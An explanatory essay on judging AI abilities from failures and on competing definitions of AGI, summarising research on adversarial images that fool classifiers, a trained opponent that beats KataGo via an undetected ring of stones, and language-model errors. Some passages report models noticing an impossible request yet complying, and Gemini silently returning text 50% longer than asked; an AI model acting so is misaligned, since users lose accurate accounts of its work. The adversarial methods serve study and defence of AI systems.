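One failure in 100 is good evidence of high ability, although the same failure would have counted against the system if it had been the only result. Eight failures are too many for slips to be a good explanation. The exact numbers depend on the assumed slip rate, but for any test it is sensible to choose the questions before seeing the answers and to count every result. The 100 questions must also differ from one another, because asking the same question 100 times shows how reliably a system fails it, not how large the gap in its ability is.

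Researchers can measure the weakness behind a known error by testing models on variations of it. Several chatbots advised users to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car had to get there too. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions with a similar hidden obstacle, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The car-wash answer therefore reflects a systematic weakness rather than an isolated slip.

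But Wu and colleagues selected questions that had caused a strong model to fail, so their results don't show how often the problem comes up in everyday use. The models also often showed that they had the relevant knowledge when asked about it without the distracting details. We can fairly conclude that these models have a serious weakness in applying common sense to certain kinds of request, but not that they lack common sense altogether. The results also provide very little evidence about the models' other abilities, such as translation.

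The kind of ability that fails matters as well as the number of failures. A system that can't recognise toy poodles can still do nearly everything else, but one that loses track of its instructions, or doesn't notice when a plan is impossible, will fail at many jobs that otherwise have little in common. A few well-confirmed failures of the second kind should lower our estimate of a system's generality more than dozens of odd mistakes about pictures of dogs.

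It also matters whether a system can correct for an error it has noticed. In a well-known illusion, people see two equal lines as unequal, but they can measure the lines and act on the measurement. This is one reason the illusion does so little damage. It limits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's comparison, because a failure that persists after the system has identified the problem is worse than an illusion people know how to correct. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, two models went along with the impossible request in more than 80% of the cases where they had pointed out the problem.

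When the stakes are high, a single failure can justify action without any judgment about the system's intelligence. If a system makes one error in 1,000 independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Even the higher rate is acceptable for suggesting film titles. But a hospital that used the system to check 500 drug doses a day could face almost three errors daily, so it should stop using the system and investigate after the first error.

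An average error rate is even less useful when someone is trying to cause errors. A burglar who finds one clothing pattern that stops a security camera from detecting him can wear it every night. The owner should replace the camera or fix the fault, even if the camera detects everyone else.

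## What have well-known AI errors revealed?

We learn little about an AI system from an error until someone finds out what caused it and whether similar questions also trigger it. Researchers have investigated several famous errors in this way. Some had narrow causes and soon disappeared, while others came back in new forms after each fix.

### Image classifiers and invisible changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers mislabel every picture they tried, using changes that people could hardly see. A leading network labelled every photograph in one altered set an ostrich. Researchers call these altered pictures **adversarial examples**.

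One network misread every adversarially altered handwritten digit. It still read 51% of digits correctly when random noise about 16 times as strong as the adversarial changes made the digits barely readable to people, so poor image quality alone doesn't explain the errors. Images designed to fool one network also fooled others. Among six digit classifiers, they caused error rates of between 2% and 87% in the other networks.

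In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that because a classifier adds up evidence from thousands of pixels, changes too small to see in any one pixel can have a large total effect. They concluded that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village.

An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenges that conclusion:

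1. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships.
2. They altered each photograph invisibly so that an ordinary classifier would put it in a different class, and changed its label to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
3. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

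If the invisible changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
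| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new classifier must have learned from patterns that people can't see but that help to tell cats from dogs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label and gives no special status to a tail or an ear.

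They don't claim this explains every adversarial example, and they mention another researcher who built some that don't use such patterns. People can also sometimes recognise the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the invisible changes from several networks could bring out a recognisable shape, such as a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are truly useful and proposes judging a feature by whether it also helps models trained in other ways.

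This dispute affects how much credit the classifiers deserve. A pattern may predict the label "cat" because of something about cats, or because of how people collected the photographs. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. The ruler was a useful clue within that collection, but it wouldn't help with a patient photographed without one. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on photographs from the same collections they trained on, so their experiment shows that the classifiers found real patterns in the pictures, but not whether those patterns come from the animals or from how the pictures were collected.

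Developers have only partly fixed the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples in training, one network's error rate on them fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. A decade later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs.

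### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo does not detect is about to be captured. Even when KataGo searched longer, examining 10 million positions per move, the opponent won 72% of games. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

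KataGo beats professionals, the opponent beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the opponent. Because these results form a cycle, we can't rank the players by head-to-head games, even within a single game with clear rules. We could rank them by their average results against a wide range of players, which would put KataGo at the top and the opponent near the bottom. The example is therefore compatible with a scale of Go ability, but we can't tell from players' positions on that scale how a particular game will go.

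Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs:

- **Practice with rings.** KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original opponent. After further training, which took only 8% as much computing power as the repair, the opponent won 92% of games.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the new KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had practised against, but a newly trained one won 90%.
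- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The new program reached professional level and still lost to ring attacks.

The repairs helped somewhat, since new opponents beat the repaired programs only about half the time at very high levels of search. But all the successful ring attacks were variations on one idea, with differences that hardly matter to people. Once the danger is explained to them, novices can defend against it in any shape. The programs had to learn almost every variation separately, which suggests that they never acquired the general concept of a ring.

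Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Two players with the same habits may rarely produce the positions that would expose their shared mistakes. KataGo's official training run switched to transformers in August 2026, but the third repair suggests this alone won't remove the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues found a second, unrelated weakness. In certain positions, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, apparently because it overlooks a rule against repeating positions. An opponent that exploited this won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, but fewer when it searched more.

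### Miscounting letters and words

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". They make this mistake mainly because language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. Software first cuts the text into **tokens**, which are common chunks of characters, and replaces each with a number. "Strawberry" might become three numbers standing for "str", "aw" and "berry". The numbers don't show which letters the chunks contain, so a model has to learn their spelling indirectly from its training data.

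Counting words causes similar trouble. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The post argues that humans and AI don't belong on the same one-dimensional scale, because no human could write computer code and speak dozens of languages but be unable to count the words in their own text.

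One reader replied that people couldn't improvise a speech of exactly 269 words without counting either, and that tokens make the task more like speaking until you have said 269 words that begin with T. Another reader gave the task to OpenAI's o3, which came out the day after the post, and it succeeded. That attempt shows that language models can do the task, though not that o3 could do it reliably. The post also said that Gemini couldn't finish the game Pokémon, but its author added a correction after learning that Gemini had.

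A model can avoid the token problem by spelling a word out letter by letter before counting, or by running a short program. The counting errors therefore revealed something about how models receive text but little about how well they reason. Gemini also gave no warning that its text was 50% longer than requested, whereas a person who couldn't keep count would probably notice and say so.

### Performance and competence

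Psychologists distinguish **competence**, what someone knows or is able to do, from **performance**, what they do on a particular occasion. A good speller may still make typing errors, for example. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that comparisons between people and machines often ignore this distinction. If a person and a machine face different constraints, a difference in their results may not reflect a difference in what they know.

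Adversarial examples illustrate his point. People may avoid a classifier's mistake because their eyes can't detect some of the fine detail that misleads it, rather than because they understand cats better. In earlier experiments by Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone, people who saw strange patterns that had fooled classifiers often guessed correctly which label the machine had given, so the machine's answers made more sense than they first appeared to.

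People make systematic errors too, such as when they see illusions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares illusions with adversarial examples, which may work because they differ from the natural images a system normally processes. Researchers can use adversarial examples to learn how a network processes images, just as psychologists use illusions to study human perception. But adversarial examples don't fool people under normal viewing conditions, and the review suggests that engineers might learn from whatever protects people.

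We can test whether an error is only one of performance by removing an obstacle unrelated to the ability and seeing whether the error goes away. Spelling a word out removes the obstacle that tokens create, and models can then count the letters. Much of the car-wash failure also seems to be one of performance, since the models often had the relevant knowledge. KataGo, by contrast, probably lacked the competence, since neither longer searches nor extra practice solved its problem with rings.

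An AI's performance still affects the people who use it, even when it has the right knowledge. A chatbot that doesn't apply what it knows can give harmful advice, just as a driver who knows what a red light means but often fails to stop is dangerous.

### Failing easy tasks and solving hard ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this pattern in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested three families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but even the largest models were not reliable on the easiest questions. Newer models also declined fewer questions, so they gave wrong answers where older ones would have avoided answering. These models are now out of date, but the results show why average accuracy is a poor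 guide to when a model can be trusted.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, report a newer example. They asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they couldn't reliably complete the task in one attempt, mostly because they chose invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The model had imported a chess library that could have validated the position. Claude Code kept using the same failing approach even after repeated feedback. Mineault and colleagues admit that newer models may no longer make this mistake.

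They also looked for a general pattern in METR's data on how task length affects success. If a task has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, the model completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the model finishes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The success rate of a worker who notices and corrects mistakes should fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

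To measure this, Mineault and colleagues divide a model's 80% time horizon by its 50% time horizon. The ratio is about 0.32 if the risk of failure stays constant during a task, and lower if the risk falls. It has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, compared with 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but have not become more like people in how they handle long tasks.

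The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The human curve comes from two estimates, that people completed half of 90-minute tasks and a fifth of 16-hour tasks. Extended to shorter tasks, the curve implies that people fail a fifth of 4-minute tasks. A low ratio can therefore come from doing badly on short tasks as well as from doing well on long ones. The curves also imply that models are more dependable than people on tasks that are short relative to each group's limits. On tasks a fifth as long as those each group completes half the time, models succeed about 80% of the time and people about 68%.

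### Do some failures reveal missing capacities?

Mitchell argues that language models are uneven because they learn by predicting text, whereas people explore the world, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. Models can also fail when a question changes only slightly. She cites a study by researchers at Apple that added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, since the small ones still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse when such details were added.

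Mitchell concludes that any world models these systems contain are unlike ours. The evidence supports this conclusion, which is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by strange intelligence. But it doesn't follow that the systems lack a capacity that intelligence requires, because a different method can be just as good. The kiwi study also tested models that are several generations old.

Mineault and colleagues make a more specific claim. They list capacities that current training instils poorly:

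- metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own work and knowing one's limits
- cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that isn't working
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, or finding new explanations for what one observes
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Mineault and colleagues call these capacities "cognitive dark matter" because they affect what people do but leave few traces in the data that models learn from. A published proof, for example, rarely includes the failed attempts or the moment when its author began to doubt a step. Companies also seldom test for these capacities. Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks that developers had reported for three leading models and found that almost all tested other abilities, such as planning and logical reasoning. A language model classified the benchmarks, so the result is approximate.

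The main argument against both accounts is that some well-known errors have disappeared. o3 succeeded at the word-counting task almost as soon as someone had used the task to show how inhuman AI was, and another reader of that post wrote that such examples "have not held up well at all". Mineault and colleagues' list may also be becoming outdated. AI systems have produced hundreds of manuscripts of new mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a serious lack of original reasoning, although proving a theorem is different from explaining an observation.

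Correcting a famous mistake is weak evidence of a general repair, because developers can train a model on that example without fixing the weakness behind it. Sceptics can point out that new examples keep replacing the old ones. But people search harder for failures as models improve, so a steady supply of new mistakes doesn't show that mistakes are as common as before.

A better test is to repair an error and then look for new variations of it, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. If they had stopped when the original opponent's win rate fell to zero, they would have thought the problem was solved. Wu and colleagues' questions with hidden obstacles could test language models in a similar way, as long as testers kept writing questions that developers hadn't seen.

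Of the capacities on the list, the evidence of a real weakness is strongest for metacognition, because the same fault appears in otherwise dissimilar tasks. Gemini didn't correct the length of its text, the chess models didn't check their positions, and some models in the car-wash experiments pointed out an obstacle and then ignored it. But the evidence suggests that metacognition is weak rather than missing, since models could hardly complete 16-hour tasks half the time if they never noticed a mistake.

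### Why are the abilities of AI systems so uneven?

Researchers often call this unevenness **jaggedness**. They usually judge it by what people find easy or hard, so a human would look jagged if the baseline were a chess program. Several papers from 2026 propose causes.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats it as a matter of gaps. Imagine all possible questions arranged along a line, with similar questions close together. An AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. If two known points are a distance X apart, the expected squared error at a distance s from one of them is:

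s(X − s) / X

The error is zero at the known points and rises to X/4 halfway between them. Jaggedness follows because some gaps are much wider than others.

Users run into an AI's weak areas more often than a simple average over the gaps would suggest. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

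Larger models have more known points. Doubling the number of points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves every error, so the AI becomes more reliable. But the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, so the AI's performance remains just as uneven.

This helps explain why both sides of the argument about vanishing errors have evidence. The largest error on the bridge falls from 2 to 1. That eliminates every failure for someone who can tolerate an error of 1.5, but someone who needs an error below 0.8 still finds failures in the middle of the longer spans. If people give better models more demanding work, they will keep finding surprising failures even though the old ones are gone.

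Gans assumes that the known points are scattered at random, so that growth fills in every region at the same rate. This is the weak point in the argument, and the Go programs don't fit it. If self-play rarely produces dangerous rings of stones, more self-play will do little to teach the programs to handle them.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers an explanation that allows for such neglected regions. Each training step improves some abilities more than others. Abilities that the training objective rewards improve most, and the rest fall behind unless they share useful mechanisms with the rewarded ones. Shu and Wei prove that concentrated training pressure produces uneven abilities, but they measure the pressure on an ability by how much each training step changes it, so this result is close to true by definition. Their predictions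 are more informative. For example, the early distribution of training pressure should predict later unevenness better than a model's size does, though they report no experiments that test this.

The three explanations suggest different remedies. On Gans's account, larger models narrow the gaps, and in the meantime users benefit from knowing which answers are reliable. Shu and Wei would add training objectives for neglected abilities. Mineault and colleagues would collect data on how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain recordings. They suggest about 500 hours as a first milestone.

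The Go experiments are a warning about the last two. In the repeated rounds of attack and repair, KataGo had plenty of relevant practice, since 18% of its training games were against an opponent that built rings. It learned to beat those opponents but didn't learn a defence that worked against new ones. Language models learn from far more varied material and may generalise better, but adding examples of a neglected skill doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the skill.

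## Does AI already have general intelligence?

By late 2026, the strongest AI models could produce new mathematics and complete long software tasks, but they did worse on METR tasks that required judgement. Other 2026 tests also gave mixed results. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on average, but 50.9% when only complete answers counted. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 82.2, compared with 19.1 for a model from August 2025. But when working in a team, the models failed some tasks they could solve alone.

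People can agree on all of these results and still disagree about whether the models have general intelligence, because they mean different things by that term.

### The case for yes

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI already has general intelligence. The four researchers' fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

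They look for both breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). No single test is decisive, so they consider three grades of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California:

- **Turing-test level** means basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did real people.
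- **Expert level** means gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level** means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think current models meet the first two grades. They don't require the third for general intelligence, since few humans reach it. Models arguably partly meet the third grade in one field, mathematics, given the work they have produced since February.

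Chen and colleagues respond to the objection about errors by saying that people also have false memories, biases and illusions, and often assert them confidently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about blind spots. But a reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are least reliable, while a language model's errors are hard to predict. Chen and colleagues don't address this difference in their reply.

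They reply to the objection about unevenness that no individual can do every cognitive task, and that we don't count it against human intelligence that an octopus can control eight arms independently. This answers the demand for perfection, but it is less convincing against the objection that models lack basic skills. Few people can do both number theory and surgery, but nearly every healthy adult can learn their way around a new building. A model that lacks such basic skills differs from people in a different way than human specialists differ from each other.

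Critics also object that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but the faster learner will probably also learn the next game faster. Their answer therefore works if intelligence is what a system can do, but not if it is, as Chollet thinks, how efficiently a system learns. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* made a related complaint about the models' huge memory and energy use, comparing the models to a projectile fired from a cannon that people credit with flight. A scientist comparing two designs for a mind would probably care how much energy each uses, though an employer might not.

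Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence requires a body. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and they think it is anthropocentric to demand motor skills. But as the commenter Daniel Story noticed, their definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, a disembodied alien could be highly intelligent without meeting the definition. They could exclude motor control from the list of cognitive tasks, but then whether AI counts as generally intelligent would depend partly on that exclusion.

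### Is behaviour good evidence?

Chen and colleagues judge models by their behaviour, as people judge one another. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which Vannacci thinks explains the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that token prediction can't fully account for.

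This standard seems too strict. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained exactly how brains produce behaviour. Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. A model that writes nonsense and a model that proves a theorem both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference between them. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

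The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument in the comments at Daily Nous. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. Maudlin concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers. When we credit another person with intelligence, we already know that they have a human brain and aren't reading the answers from a phone.

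The example shows that good answers can't guarantee intelligence. But Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, and Chen and colleagues claim only that behavioural evidence accumulates. Since no one could build the table, success on many unfamiliar questions is still good evidence that a system is doing more than looking up answers. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the case that AI already has general intelligence to functionalism, roughly the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. All of these objections concern whether intelligence can be inferred from behaviour, so they apply equally to a single score and to a capability profile.

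*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on another reply that they published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replace this with success on benchmarks, which developers can train for. In an experiment they describe, people and language models often reached the same verdicts about how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

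The experiment shows a real weakness in the models' behaviour, which we can accept without settling what goes on inside them. Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other evidence is already out of date, such as their claim in early 2026 that models struggled with long tasks and had solved only isolated open problems in mathematics. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but the gain depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do.

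### Yes in one sense, no in another

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the question is flawed. In *Turing cycles*, he describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. He also criticises Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and robots from films.

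*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five kinds of definition of AGI to assess the claim, common between 2023 and 2025, that AI models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Are the models of 2024–2025 AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | They beat educated adults at many tasks |
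| Human work replaced | Undecided | Too little evidence that they replace workers broadly |
| Level of performance and breadth | Only "emerging" AGI | They fall short of the "competent" level |
| A full profile of human abilities | No | They have serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No | The best competition entry solved 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy |

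The phrase "well-educated adult" causes much of the confusion. People who claim that AI already has general intelligence often suggest that it matches such a person in every area, when their evidence shows only that it beats them at many tasks, which is far easier.

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and some of the evidence is now old. The puzzles in the last row come from a version of ARC-AGI, and by August 2026 the best models were probably better than the average person at the group of abilities such puzzles measure. New results can therefore change the answer in a row, but we can't use them to choose between rows.

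### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the profile approach. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability, each worth 10 points, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence and adapts psychologists' tests to measure them. It leaves out physical skills to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and motors.

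| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models' scores in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 table in November. Newer models would presumably score higher overall, but not in mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks for skills such as algebra and calculus. A model that proves new theorems can't gain another point there.

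GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 in seven areas and equal in three, so it dominates GPT-4 and we can rank the two without the totals. The totals add estimates of how much GPT-5 improved and how far it still has to go, and both estimates depend on weighting the areas equally.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its cognitive areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5's marks in the four closest areas average 7.75 out of 10. If we give it zero for sensorimotor ability because it has no body, its total is about 39%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* instead sorts eight of the areas into two groups and leaves out vision and hearing. GPT-5's marks average 66% in the group made up mostly of acquired knowledge and 47% in the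 group made up of reasoning, working memory and speed.

Equal weights also let strengths hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember a new colleague's name the next day. Multiplying the ten marks would be no better, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero despite GPT-5's progress. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes an alternative to the plain average.

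The weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, however. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every area, whatever positive weights the areas have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to arbitrary weights therefore applies to the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI, but not to the claim that GPT-5 isn't AGI.

The contents of the checklist are still open to objection. A deaf person would lose marks for hearing, and Stephen Hawking would have lost marks for speed, since the tests include how fast someone can write and move a pointer. Because some brilliant people would fail it, the checklist is a poor test of whether a system has general intelligence at all, though it is more useful for finding out what a system still lacks.

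### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, separates performance from generality. Aguilera Briones explains that its performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and that each can apply to a narrow or a general system. A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow. This is clearer than the traditional ladder, which puts breadth and performance on one axis. The framework classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI" and no public system as "Competent AGI".

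An uneven system still has no obvious level. If a model is superhuman at mathematics, competent at conversation and poor at reading maps, raters have to decide how many tasks must reach a given level before the whole system is assigned that level. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of benchmarks would need to include but didn't supply one, so raters have a lot of freedom.

Google DeepMind's later proposal avoids an overall level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

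- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- generation (producing speech, text or movements)
- metacognition and executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, each of which combines several other faculties

They would test an AI system on private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations.

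That second standard is higher than it may sound. If people's scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for human tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Requiring this of AGI would ask more of a machine than most humans can manage, which supports Chen and colleagues' complaint that people apply a double standard. Burnell and colleagues themselves, however, don't say where AGI begins.

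They do not yet reach a verdict on current models. The profiles they show are hypothetical, and they say good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These include some of the abilities in which current models seem weakest.

### Giving up generality as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a critic of today's language models, propose dropping AGI as the goal of AI research. They argue that a good definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and that the popular ones all fail. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats human ability as general when humans are specialised. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They say OpenAI's, which refers to most economically valuable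 work, can't be assessed because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The objection to Legg and Hutter is weak. Their formula measures degrees of intelligence, so it can be useful even if no system reaches the maximum.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose making adaptability the goal instead and measuring progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. This has a practical advantage over a checklist because testers can always invent another task. But they must still decide how to weight different tasks if one system learns chess in an hour and driving in a year, while another does the reverse.

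The proposal is also more general than its rhetoric suggests. It aims for AI that can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, which is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. The main difference is that Goldfeder and colleagues expect separate specialists to do better than one general system. For example, they think the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry. AlphaFold supports their view, but the early language models that beat specialised systems at many language tasks are evidence against it, so whether to specialise probably depends on how much the tasks have in common.

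### Giving up the ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose "jettisoning the narrow AI / AGI / superintelligence paradigm". They treat generality as a matter of degree, so on their account there is no plain yes or no answer to whether current AI has general intelligence. One can say that chatbots are more general than a chess program and arguably still much narrower than humans, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that this depends on how one divides up tasks and environments.

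Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Chen and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. Both groups deny that there is a sharp threshold for general intelligence, allow for minds very unlike ours, and refuse to treat isolated errors as disqualifying. They disagree mostly about whether it is useful to compare a model's whole range of abilities with a human's. Chen and colleagues think the models' range is broad enough to count as general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also describe general intelligence as success over a "broad enough" range of goals and environments, but they think how broad is enough depends on what someone is interested in.

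That suggests we can still ask yes-or-no questions about generality without ranking systems on a single scale, by asking about a particular job. For example, people can check whether a system is general enough to run the accounts of a small company. The answer may be yes even if the system couldn't replace a nurse.

### What could replace "AGI" in contracts and laws?

Lawyers and regulators can't leave the matter open when a document gives AGI legal consequences. Suppose a contract gives an investor access to a developer's technology until the developer builds AGI. Depending on which definition in the table above applies, the investor's rights might already have ended or might last for years. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can apply such a clause until someone has fixed the definition and decided who certifies that a system meets it.

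It matters who certifies AGI because developers have an interest in the answer. *Pathways to AGI* notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models. It also reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's ability to code about as well as the company's top engineers. A company may benefit from telling investors that it has built AGI and telling regulators that it hasn't. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who can verify the result and who may revise the terms.

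A more precise document would name the capability that its authors care about:

- **A contract** about replacing staff could require a system to complete 90% of 500 unseen jobs, drawn from agreed occupations, at a lower cost than people.
- **A law** against AI-assisted cyberattacks could apply once a system can break into well-defended networks, whether or not it can also drive a car.
- **A company policy** on automated research could take effect when AI does a stated share of the company's research tasks without help.

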